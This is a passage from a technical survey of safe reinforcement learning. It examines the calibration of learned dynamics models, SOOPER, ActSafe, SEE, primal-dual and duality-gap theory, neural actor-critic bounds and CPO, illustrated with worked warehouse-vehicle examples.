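
The factors would bring coverage to 68% with the original forecasting method, and a dash marks a value Singh did not measure. Independent networks did better but still fell short. They also had more parameters in total, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

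The individual members' noise estimates were even less accurate, 1,827 times smaller than the actual one-step error. Singh traced this to the training loss, which is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian N(μ, σ²). For an outcome y, the expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², so training pushes σ towards zero however noisy the data are. The likelihood that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use does not have this flaw.

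Disagreement nevertheless tended to be larger where the actual error was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This may be enough for a penalty that steers a policy away from uncertain regions, but a safety proof also needs the size of the error.

Singh then tried a separate correction factor for each forecast length, fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth. For the published model, this restored the coverage of the one-standard-deviation interval to its expected level. Over 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation interval still covered only 84% of cases instead of the expected 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

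All the data came from one robot with one gait on flat ground, so even the unseen episodes did not test the models on new terrain. For the retrained models on unseen episodes, the correction factors met Singh's calibration criterion in only 72 of 180 checks, although the pooled coverage over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly the target.

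## Exploring with a calibrated model and a safe fallback policy

Even with reliable error bands, a learner needs a rule for when to try something new and when to return to its fallback policy. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) checks each action before taking it and switches to the fallback as soon as the pessimistic cost exceeds the budget. Wendl and colleagues state one theorem about its safety and another about its regret. They also tested a neural version in simulation and on a small race car.

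SOOPER limits the expected *discounted* cost of a drive to a budget b. A cost incurred t steps into the drive is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If each contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, a contact after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the total, and a vehicle that touches an obstacle at every step of an endless drive accumulates a discounted cost of 100.

### The set of plausible models

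The set of plausible dynamics contains every candidate that, at every state and action, lies within the error band μₙ ± βₙσₙ of every model learned so far. New models can only remove candidates from this set. Strong calibration means that the true dynamics always remain in it.

Before the first drive, the set comes from prior knowledge, such as a simulator with a known error bound, and the fallback has to be safe given that knowledge.

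### The pessimistic cost of switching

Suppose the vehicle takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback to the end of the drive. To be pessimistic, the learner needs the highest expected cost of this plan under any plausible model. Wendl and colleagues call that search intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the plan with the central prediction μₙ and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

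Q(s, a) = E [ Σ γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ ‖σₙ(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ].

The safety theorem prescribes the penalty factor

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) β/σ,

where m is the number of state dimensions and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. C̄ is the highest possible cost of one step or the bound on the kernel, whichever is larger.

The formula follows from comparing two Gaussian distributions. If the predicted next state is off by a distance Δ, the error in the expected future cost is at most Δ/σ times the largest possible future cost, C̄γ/(1 − γ). The factor (1 + √m)β converts the model's uncertainty into a bound on Δ. More noise makes the bound smaller because the Gaussians for two slightly different predictions overlap more.

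With γ = 0.99, four state dimensions, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and C̄ = 1, the factor is

λ = 99 × 3 × 2/0.1 = 5,940.

An uncertainty of 0.002 at a single step adds about 12 to the predicted cost. An uncertainty of 0.017 adds more than 99, which is the cost of touching an obstacle in every step that follows.

### The running cost account

During a drive, SOOPER adds up the discounted costs that have actually occurred. Before each step it draws an action from the learned policy and computes

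Φ = cost so far + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t).

If Φ is below b, the vehicle takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback, and the proof requires it to stay on the fallback for the rest of the drive.

For example, suppose the budget is 10. After 50 steps the vehicle has accumulated a cost of 4, and later costs are multiplied by 0.605. The simulated cost of the proposed action followed by the fallback is 8 before any penalty. If the model has no uncertainty, Φ is 4 + 0.605 × 8 = 8.84, and the vehicle takes the action. With an uncertainty of 0.002 at this step, Φ rises to about 16.0, and the vehicle switches to the fallback.

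The account gives the learned policy more freedom than a fixed safe region would. A vehicle that has driven carefully so far can enter places the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback can still get it out with an expected cost within the allowed limit.

With the prescribed penalty factor, however, the vehicle would hardly ever try a new action. If the fallback's true cost is 4, the penalties along the whole route must total less than 6 for any new action to pass at the start of a drive. A constant uncertainty u adds 5,940 × 100 × u, so u must be below about 0.00001. A Gaussian process becomes that certain about a point only after roughly 400 million readings at or very near it. Until then, the vehicle follows its fallback policy, which is safe but doesn't improve.

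Wendl and colleagues do not state which penalty factor λ their main experiments used. In a separate experiment, they varied λ on a task where a cart must swing up a pole. Larger values made the agent satisfy the constraint more consistently but earn less reward. In practice, λ is a setting to tune, but the theorem covers only values at least as large as its formula requires.

### A gap in the safety proof

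The published proof is by induction. The vehicle took its previous action only because following it with the fallback would meet the safety limit on average under every plausible model, so it can still switch to the fallback if the next action fails that test. This argument holds for a single decision, but it seems to fail over several decisions when the motion is random.

Suppose the model is exact and the budget is 1. Waiting in an aisle has zero cost, but the vehicle can earn reward by attempting a shortcut across a wet patch. Half of all attempts leave it wedged against a shelf, with a discounted cost of 1.9 from then on, and the other half return it to where it started. The first attempt has a predicted cost of 0.99 × 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.94, which is within the budget, so it passes. If the vehicle returns, its accumulated cost is still zero. The second attempt then has a predicted cost of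 0.93 and also passes, as does every later attempt for as long as the vehicle keeps returning.

A vehicle that keeps trying will eventually get wedged, and its expected discounted cost is 1.86, almost twice the budget. The proof averages the cost of switching over lucky and unlucky outcomes, but the vehicle switches only after unlucky ones and otherwise takes the same risk again. Gaussian noise can produce the same pattern, for instance if a small sideways drift determines whether the vehicle slides into the shelf.

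One repair would be to deduct from the budget the extra cost each action is expected to cause, whether or not that cost occurs. The first attempt would then use up 0.94 of the budget, leaving too little for the second. The expected total of these deductions, plus the fallback's expected cost from the start, equals the true expected cost of the drive, so limiting the deductions also limits that cost. The original account does not have this problem if the motion has no randomness, but the theorem assumes Gaussian noise.

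### Planning that ends at the switch

SOOPER trains its policy on simulated drives in the learned model. A simulated drive ends when the test would trigger the fallback on the real vehicle. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the lowest value that any plausible model gives for the rest of the drive under the fallback.

Suppose a plan through a narrow aisle earns 3 before it triggers the switch, and the fallback would earn at least 2 from there, so the plan is worth 5. Training would favour a wider route that earns 8 and never triggers the switch. If the only other route earned 4, training would favour the aisle, and the vehicle would actually collect at least 5 on average.

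The planning problem has no separate constraint, because the ending already accounts for safety, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it. The simulated agent is also free to try dangerous manoeuvres, since only the real vehicle has to pass the test before every action.

In an ablation, Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings. The agent then received no signal that it had triggered the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs on the pole and race-car tasks. With the early endings, it used the fallback less as training went on. They also replaced the planning problem with a standard constrained solver while keeping the safety test. This version learned more slowly and reached lower rewards, and the regret theorem does not cover it.

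### The bonus for uncertain states

The safe choices available at first may not include the best policy. To find it, the vehicle has to collect data that lower the predicted cost of switching, even where it expects little reward. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus to the simulated reward:

(λ_explore + λ_expand) ‖σₙ(s, a)‖.

The first weight compensates for errors in the predicted reward, and the second encourages the vehicle to reduce the uncertainty that triggers unnecessary switches. Both use the same σₙ, so a single policy pursues reward, exploration and a larger safe set.

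The theorem's weights are again far too large to use in practice. With the values above, a reward of at most 1 per step, and C̄ = 1, λ_explore is 35,640. If the rates of change and all other unspecified factors are 1, λ_expand is about 6 × 10¹⁶. The total discounted reward of a drive is at most 100, so the policy would pursue uncertainty almost regardless of its task. Wendl and colleagues varied the combined weight on the pole task and found a single best value, below which the agent explored too little and above which it lost reward by exploring too much.

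### What the two theorems state

Both theorems assume independent Gaussian noise of constant variance, known rates of change, a safe fallback and strong calibration. Each component of the dynamics must also have a norm of at most B, a known constant, in the RKHS of a bounded kernel. The fallback must draw its actions from a Gaussian distribution truncated at the action limits, and in every state its true expected cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy, with probability at least 1 − δ.

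The analysis also assumes that the best safe policy stays strictly below the budget and that its action probabilities have a bounded density. For simplicity, it treats rewards and costs as known, although an appendix sketches an extension to learned ones.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that the vehicle executes has an expected discounted cost of at most b in every episode. The regret theorem adds that, with the same probability, the total regret over N episodes is at most of order

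Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the information gain from about N log N steps. Earlier methods of this kind first explore without regard to reward and then bound only the quality of the final policy. Here the reward lost in every training episode counts.

The comparison between the fallback and the best safe policy matters for the regret theorem. If the fallback incurs more cost than the best safe policy from some states, the vehicle may not be able to enter them, because switching to the fallback there would exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that SOOPER then converges only to the best policy from which this fallback can always take over within the budget.

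The proof relies on the fallback being random. The best policy's data-gathering routes may trigger the switch to the fallback, so the proof has to show that the fallback's own actions collect comparable information. It bounds how much more likely an action can be under the best policy than under the fallback. This bound contains the factor exp(D²/2σ_a²), where D is the diameter of the action set and σ_a is the spread of the fallback's actions. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1, the factor is about 9 million at σ_a = 0.5 and about 10¹⁷⁴ at σ_a = 0.1. The regret bound contains the square of this factor, so a fallback with little randomness makes the regret bound far worse.

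### Information gain and the exponent 7/2

The large exponent on Γ comes from the weights. The error-band multiplier β grows like √Γ, and the weight λ_expand grows like β³. The proof squares this weight, which gives Γ³, and multiplies it by the total uncertainty over all episodes, which is of order √(ΓN). The product is of order Γ^(7/2)√N.

If Γ grows like N^p, the bound grows like N^(7p/2 + 1/2), which is sublinear only if p < 1/7. The Matérn comparison suggested p = (d − 1)/d for a ReLU tangent kernel with d inputs, which is at least 1/2 when d ≥ 2. At that rate, the bound is of order N^2.25 for two inputs and N^3.8 for 20, while regret can never exceed order N.

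Matérn kernels satisfy the condition only if their smoothness ν exceeds three times the number of inputs. For a vehicle with four state variables and two controls, ν must exceed 18. The squared-exponential kernel satisfies the condition for any number of inputs. But with six inputs and constants set to one, the bound falls below N only after about 10¹²⁰ drives, or nearly 10¹⁷ with a linear kernel.

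As with other kernel methods, the safety theorem requires the error bands to contain the true dynamics but doesn't require Γ to grow slowly.

### Simulated tasks with shifted dynamics

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in one version of each task and then continued learning in another version with different dynamics. The five tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged walker and a humanoid walk, steering a robot to a goal past hazards, and driving a race car around obstacles. For the race car, only the second simulator modelled the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

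The fallbacks came from a method that varies the simulator's physical parameters and adds a cost where the variants disagree about the next state. All methods started from the same fallback:

- SOOPER;
- SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm that also uses a backup policy;
- CRPO and a primal-dual method, two constrained optimisers without a safety guarantee during learning.

For each method, the researchers recorded the largest cost during training and the gain in reward over the fallback. They estimated both from batches of 128 drives and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER satisfied the constraint in all five tasks, and in each its reward was on par with or higher than that of every baseline that also satisfied the constraint.

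Five safe runs are limited evidence for a high probability of safety. A method whose training runs fail 45% of the time has a 5% chance of five safe runs in a row. The average over 128 drives can also stay within the budget when individual drives exceed it, though the theorem also concerns the average. The experiments add up costs without discounting, which is stricter than the theorem's measure for the same budget.

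Further tests changed one condition at a time. On the navigation task, the researchers reduced the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned faster than a version of SAILR that braked the robot whenever it intervened, although both kept the robot within the constraint. Neither method learned within 200 episodes when it trained its policy from scratch, even though SOOPER could still call its fallback. The fallback's experience therefore matters for exploration as well as for safety.

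The researchers also added random errors of up to 0.25 to the actions, which range from −1 to 1. This violated the theorem's assumption that noise is Gaussian and added directly to the next state. SOOPER satisfied the constraint without a drop in performance, using fallback policies trained without such errors.

### Images, recorded data and a real car

In an image-based version of the pole task, the agent received three consecutive grey-scale images of 64 × 64 pixels instead of the cart's position and speed. A network trained in advance under different dynamics compressed the images, and SOOPER learned the dynamics of the compressed representation. SOOPER satisfied the constraint and came close to the best reward. The theorem applies only if the compressed representation follows smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, which nobody has established.

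The experiment with an offline start used a cautious fallback policy trained only on 2 million transitions collected from a navigation task. SOOPER then improved on this policy through live interaction and outperformed all the baselines while satisfying the constraint.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its motors and the motion-capture system. Collisions incurred a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and the car ended with roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback.

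In a second experiment on the car, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded real-world transitions. The car again improved and satisfied the constraint over five seeds. The hardware results suggest that the implementation works but don't confirm the theorem's assumptions, although Wendl and colleagues present them as empirical evidence that the theory carries over to the real world.

### Where the implementation leaves the theorem

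The theorem assumes RKHS dynamics and strong calibration. Nobody has established either for the neural ensemble whose disagreement the implementation uses as σₙ. Poor calibration can change the vehicle's decision. In the example with a budget of 10, an uncertainty of 0.002 raised Φ to 16 and triggered the switch. Singh found that the legged-robot ensemble's standard deviations were too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step. With the same error here, the reported uncertainty would be 0.0003 and the penalty 1.8 instead of 12. Φ would then be about 9.93, and the vehicle would take the action.

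The predicted cost of switching also has errors. The theorem uses the exact expected value of the penalised costs, but the implementation estimates it with another neural network trained on simulated drives. If this network underestimates the cost, the vehicle may switch too late even when the dynamics model is perfectly calibrated. An imperfectly trained driving policy is less dangerous, because the theorem allows any policy to propose actions.

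Even a correct theorem would limit only the expected cost, so individual drives could still exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues list high-probability constraints on particular states as future work, along with learning from one continuous drive without resets.

### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) tests a whole policy before the drive instead of testing each action during it. A policy may run if its highest expected cost under all plausible models is within the budget. Because the test covers everything the policy might do after lucky and unlucky outcomes, it avoids the problem with SOOPER's running account.

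ActSafe starts with a non-empty set of safe policies. In the first stage, it ignores the task's reward and chooses from this set the policy whose trajectory is expected to have the greatest total uncertainty. The resulting data lower the pessimistic cost estimates, so new policies can be added to the set. In the theoretical version, a policy is added if the pessimistic cost of a policy already in the set, plus a bound on the difference between the two, is within the budget. After n* episodes, the second stage maximises reward within the enlarged set.

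The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, cost and dynamics that change at bounded rates, continuous policies, and dynamics with a bounded norm in an RKHS. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is safe, and the final policy is within ε of the best one reachable through a chosen number of expansions. The first stage has to be long enough that

n*/(Γβ⁴) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ × constants/ε²,

where T is the length of a drive and H is the number of expansions. Take 50 steps, four state dimensions, rewards, costs and initial uncertainty of at most 1, noise of 0.1, β = 2 and one expansion. To come within 1 of the best reward, when the maximum is 50, the first stage needs about 35 trillion drives times the information gain. Because β grows like √Γ, the condition can be met for every ε only if Γ grows more slowly than n^(1/3). That is less demanding than SOOPER's threshold of 1/7, but the suggested rate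 for ReLU tangent kernels fails it too.

Using Gaussian-process models, As and colleagues tested ActSafe for ten episodes each on a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no safety cost. A version that planned with the average prediction and an existing exploration method without constraints were both unsafe. ActSafe earned less reward than either because it was more cautious.

For image-based navigation, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks and treated its members as the complete set of plausible models. This set contains the true dynamics only if one of the networks is exactly right. ActSafe also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety did not count, less than 5% of all the data, because a randomly initialized network cannot support safe exploration without prior knowledge. After this warm-up, it violated the constraint much less than the baselines over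 ten seeds, but its reward was slightly below that of the strongest baseline. In harder tasks with rare rewards, it violated the constraint once.

SOOPER's regret bound covers all episodes, whereas ActSafe may collect almost no reward during its first stage. Wendl and colleagues did not compare SOOPER with ActSafe in their experiments, so their results do not show which method learns faster in practice.

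### SAILR and MASE

Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced SAILR in 2021. Like SOOPER, it ends a training episode when its fallback policy has to intervene, so that the agent learns to avoid interventions. According to Wendl and colleagues, SAILR leaves the designer to set the reward for such an ending. If that reward is too low, the agent may avoid the fallback even where using it would be best. SOOPER instead uses a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's remaining reward, so the designer doesn't have to set this value.

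SAILR's performance guarantee also depends on interventions becoming rare. Wendl and colleagues note that the SAILR analysis gives no formal conditions under which this happens. They provide such conditions in their own regret proof, which shows that the model's uncertainty shrinks as long as the information gain grows slowly enough.

MASE, which Wachi, Hashimoto, Shen and Hashimoto introduced in 2023, enforces high-probability constraints on safe states. Its main assumption is that an emergency stop is available in every state and effectively stops time, which Wendl and colleagues describe as restrictive. A stationary robot arm may come close to meeting this assumption, but a vehicle at full speed half a metre from a shelf does not, because it keeps moving while it brakes.

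### When a safe zone and a model stop improving

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far safe exploration can go when every state must satisfy the constraints. The paper assumes deterministic dynamics. Its model assigns each state and action a set of possible next states, and is calibrated if that set always contains the true next state.

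A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every next state that is possible under the model also belongs to a pair in the zone. A vehicle in such a zone therefore always has another safe action, unlike one that is too close to a shelf to brake in time.

Data from inside the zone can enlarge it only if they also restrict the possible outcomes outside. Suppose a push takes the vehicle to exactly 0.30 metres from a shelf, and each unit of change in the push changes the next position by at most 2 metres. A push stronger by 0.05 units must leave the vehicle between 0.20 and 0.40 metres from the shelf. The learner can add the stronger push to the zone if it has a safe way to continue from every position in that range. Yang and colleagues prove that some continuity assumption of this sort is necessary for the zone to grow beyond the largest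 one the current model permits.

Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to rule out as many of the model's possible transitions as it can. They prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes more uncertain, and that the process converges to an equilibrium where neither can improve. The final zone can be smaller than one found with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, because the data needed to enlarge it may lie in places the vehicle cannot safely visit.

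Yang and colleagues show that the second step, finding the least uncertain model, is equivalent to the clique decision problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Their practical version removes only the transitions that pass a simpler test. In experiments on classic control tasks, it expanded the zone without violating a constraint and reached equilibrium within a few iterations. The setting lets the learner start a run in any state it chooses, which a real vehicle usually can't do.

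| Method | What stays within the limit | Main prior knowledge | Guarantee on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | expected discounted cost in every episode, subject to the gap in the proof | fallback and calibrated model | regret over all episodes |
| ActSafe | expected total cost in every episode | set of safe policies and calibrated model | near-best final policy within the reachable set |
| SEE | every state | calibrated set of outcomes for each action | convergence to an equilibrium zone |

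SEE's guarantee cannot simply be added to SOOPER, because Gaussian noise can in principle move the vehicle any distance in one step. Any state could then come next, so no feasible zone can exclude the unsafe ones. A per-state guarantee for SOOPER's setting would have to allow a small probability of failure or assume bounded noise.

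## Constrained optimisation of neural policies

SOOPER and ActSafe test actions or policies against a learned model of the dynamics. Other methods use no such model and adjust the weights of a policy network in small steps that raise its reward or lower its cost. Several of these methods have convergence theorems. Some of the theorems bound the cost of every policy used to drive the vehicle during training, while others bound only the average cost over the run.

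### A price on cost

Most of these methods start from the *Lagrangian*, which subtracts a charge for exceeding the budget b from the reward:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b).

The number λ ≥ 0, the *multiplier*, is the price of one unit of expected cost. A *primal-dual method* repeats two steps:

1. Hold the price fixed and improve the policy. This is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost.
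2. Hold the policy fixed and change the price from λ to [λ + α(C(π) − b)]₊, where α is a step size.

The price rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it.

Suppose a policy consists of a single number, the vehicle's speed v, between 0 and 2 metres per second. A drive earns 4v − v² on average and causes 0.1v contact steps, and the budget is 0.1. The best safe speed is then 1, with a reward of 3. For a given price between 0 and 40, the Lagrangian is highest at v = 2 − λ/20. With a starting price of zero and α = 300, the first six rounds are:

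| Round | Price | Speed | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.200 | no |
| 2 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.050 | yes |
| 3 | 15 | 1.25 | 0.125 | no |
| 4 | 22.5 | 0.88 | 0.088 | yes |
| 5 | 18.8 | 1.06 | 0.106 | no |
| 6 | 20.6 | 0.97 | 0.097 | yes |

The Lagrange multiplier overshoots in the second round and then settles at 20, but every other policy along the way is unsafe. With a smaller step of α = 30, the multiplier climbs towards 20 without overshooting, but every policy exceeds the budget. With α = 400, the multiplier alternates between 0 and 40 forever, so the vehicle either drives at full speed or stands still.

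Even this last run has an average cost of exactly 0.1, because each update of the price records how far the policy was from the budget. If the price never hits zero, adding up the updates gives

Σ (C(πₖ) − b) = (final price − starting price)/α.

In the table's run, this total approaches 20/300, or about 0.067, as the number of rounds grows. If the Lagrange multiplier reaches zero, the total can only be smaller. A bound on the multiplier therefore bounds the average excess over the budget, which is the kind of guarantee that primal-dual theorems usually give. Safe policies offset unsafe ones in that average. The excesses of the unsafe policies alone add up to about 0.13, twice the total.

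### The duality gap

For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. The best safe policy π⋆ stays within the budget, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward R(π⋆), and therefore g(λ) ≥ R(π⋆) for every λ. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that minimises g. The *duality gap* is the minimum of g minus R(π⋆).

In the warehouse example from the opening, the duality gap is zero if the vehicle can randomise between the two routes. The short route earned 10 and caused 0.2 contact steps, while the detour earned 6 and caused none. With a contact limit of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20, the short route's Lagrangian is 10 − 20 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 8 and the detour's is 6 − 20 × (0 − 0.1) = 8. At any other multiplier, one of the two is higher than 8, so the lowest value of g is 8. This equals the reward of the best safe policy, which chooses each route with probability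 1/2. If the vehicle could not randomise, the best safe reward would be 6 and the gap would be 2.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy stays strictly within the budget. This is not obvious, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses the fact that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set, so for any two policies there is a third whose reward and cost lie halfway between theirs, which makes the curve of best rewards concave. Some straight line therefore touches the curve from above at the actual budget, and its slope is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the example of the two routes, the best reward is 6 + 20b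 for budgets b up to 0.2, so the slope is 20.

The right multiplier alone does not guarantee a safe policy, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that this theorem seems to make a constrained problem no harder than an ordinary one once the multipliers are found. With a multiplier of 20, the short route, the detour and the coin toss all have a Lagrangian of 8. A learning algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian could therefore return any of the three, including the short route, which uses twice the budget.

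The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a range, and the duality gap is not zero. The gap is zero when the range shrinks to a point. A designer who wants the constraint to hold under every plausible model, as it does in SOOPER's safety theorem, therefore cannot assume that the gap is zero.

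### Policies that a network can represent

A network with a fixed number of weights represents only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a class of policies ε-universal if it can imitate any policy so closely that, in every state, the differences between the action probabilities add up to at most ε. The lowest value of g over such a class is at most R(π⋆), and it falls short of R(π⋆) by at most

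(r_max + λ_ε c_max) · ε/(1 − γ),

where r_max and c_max bound the reward and cost of one step. The price λ_ε solves the dual problem for a budget that is smaller by c_max ε/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a small difference in actions can lead to different states later in the drive. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and λ_ε = 20, the bound for a class with ε = 0.01 allows a shortfall of 21 out of a maximum discounted total reward of 100. Reducing this shortfall to 1 requires ε to be below about 0.0005. Some policy must also be able to meet the tightened budget. With ε = 0.01, the tightened budget is 1 lower than the original, so no policy can meet it if the original is below 1. The multiplier λ_ε is then infinite, and the bound gives no information.

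Policies computed by neural networks are not automatically ε-universal, even though the networks are often described as universal approximators. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks usually output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Suppose the vehicle can pass a shelf directly ahead on either side. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has a distribution with two peaks, but a Gaussian with the same mean steers most often straight at the shelf.

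### Finding the best policy for a price

The dual problem is convex and has one multiplier per constraint. For fixed multipliers, however, finding the network weights that maximise the Lagrangian is a non-convex problem. Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their convergence theorem by assuming that, for any multipliers, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within a fixed error of the maximum. The theorem then bounds the number of multiplier updates needed to bring g close to R(π⋆).

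The bound is large even with this assumption. Take a safety signal of at most 1 per step with γ = 0.99, a threshold of 50 on its discounted total, and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at 0 and has an optimal value of 20. By the theorem, limiting each of the two errors caused by the multiplier updates to 1 may take up to 250,000 rounds, each of which trains a policy almost to the optimum. The result concerns the value of g at the final multiplier and does not bound the discounted total of the safety signal for any policy used along the way.

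Paternain and colleagues tested a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, where a shortest-path algorithm could find the exact best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. When they used this algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step per round. It was larger for coarser policies, which had to act the same way across whole blocks of squares, and with the coarsest the agent could not learn a successful policy.

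Designers normally update large networks with single gradient steps, because training a policy to convergence before every update of the Lagrange multiplier would take too long. Earlier proofs for such parallel updates let the policy change much faster than the multiplier, so that the multiplier is practically constant while the policy adapts. Training can still get stuck at a poor local optimum, such as a policy that scrapes the shelves. The multiplier then keeps rising, but a higher multiplier helps only if some small change to the network's weights reduces the scraping.

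### Convergence with neural critics

Actor-critic methods train a policy network, the *actor*, and a *critic* network that estimates action values for the current policy. Constrained versions use one critic for the reward and one for each constraint. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* uses linear critics. In each round, it estimates one direction of improvement for the reward and one for the constraint, weights the second by the current Lagrange multiplier and adds the two.

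*Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) proves an error bound for neural critics of order T^(−1/2) after about T observed transitions, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate it cites for this setting is T^(−1/4). With constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 transitions at the new rate and 100 million at the old one.

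The difficulty is the critic's *bias*, its average error after a limited amount of training. Random errors partly cancel over many policy updates, but a bias pushes every update the same way. Removing it by training the critic for a million steps before each update would use up all the data. Naskar and Aggarwal instead choose the length of training at random. Let X_h be the critic's estimate after h steps, and suppose the shortest run has 56 steps. The algorithm picks a level j with probability 2^(−j) and uses

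X₅₆ + 2^j (X at 56·2^j steps − X at 56·2^(j−1) steps).

In the average over j, the factor 2^j cancels the probability of each j, so the differences telescope and only the term for the longest permitted run remains. With a cap of one million steps, the estimate has the bias of a run of about 900,000 steps, but the average run is only about 784 steps long. The estimate is noisier, but the policy updates can tolerate this.

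The theorem bounds the expected cost averaged over all policies of the run, with high probability over the critics' random starting weights. The bound also includes two error terms that do not shrink with more data, one from the limits of the policy class and one from the limits of the critic. If the critic's mean squared error is 0.0001 at best, the critic's term is of order 0.01 per step, while the vehicle's budget of 0.1 contact steps in a 50-step drive is only 0.002 per step.

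The assumptions are also demanding:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and under every policy the vehicle keeps returning to every state. This includes the collision states, so no policy avoids them for good.
- The policy must remain sensitive to its weights in every direction. For a policy with a separate table entry per state, this holds if every action keeps some minimum probability, so such a policy can never rule out a dangerous action completely.
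- The critics stay close to their starting weights, as in the theory of the neural tangent kernel, and their width grows in proportion to T. For a million transitions and a constant of one, each weight matrix between two hidden layers has 10¹² entries.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the policy nearly safe after every update. CPO limits how far each update can move the policy and computes a new Lagrange multiplier for each update instead of carrying one over from the last.

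To predict the effect of an update, CPO uses the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which an action is better (or, for costs, worse) than the policy's average choice in that state. The difference in expected discounted cost between a new policy and the old one is exactly

(1/(1 − γ)) × the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions,

where the average is over the states that the new policy visits. The learner has no data on those states yet, so CPO averages over the states that the old policy visits. If the new policy steers slightly closer to the shelves, this may look harmless in each familiar state, but after 50 steps the vehicle is somewhere else.

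CPO keeps this error small by limiting the *KL divergence* between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. Each update maximises the average reward advantage under two conditions. The predicted cost must be at most b, and the KL divergence, averaged over states, must be at most δ. (Here δ is a step size, not a probability of failure.) The set of policies that satisfy the second condition is the *trust region*. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected cost is then at most

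b + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value.

This bound covers every policy of the run, and the slack does not accumulate, because each update starts from the actual cost of the current policy. But the slack is enormous. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is

0.141 × 0.99/0.0001 ≈ 1,400,

while the discounted cost of a drive can never exceed 100. Even for γ = 0.9, the slack of 12.7 exceeds the maximum of 10. To bring it down to 1 at γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. For a Gaussian policy with fixed spread, that allows an update to shift the average action by 0.01% of a standard deviation.

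Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees the new policy satisfies the constraint. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing the sum with the budget. With the same γ and ε, the added term is about 14,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. If the current policy is 0.06 below the budget and the update leaves its predicted cost unchanged, the average action may move by at most six millionths of a standard deviation. In practice they use the trust region, because the guaranteed update's steps would be too small.

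The neural implementation also departs from the theorem in other steps, and no theorem bounds the cost of the policies it produces. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, all estimated from sampled trajectories. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. If the approximate problem has no solution, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost. Achiam and colleagues also raise the cost of states that, according to a learned model, are likely to lead to an unsafe state soon.

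### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) needs neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a safe starting policy. In each round, it estimates the expected cost of the current policy. If the estimate is at most the budget plus a tolerance, CRPO takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes one step to lower the cost. It switches between the two as soon as the estimate crosses this threshold, whereas a primal-dual method may keep penalising cost for many rounds after the policy has become safe, until its multiplier has fallen.

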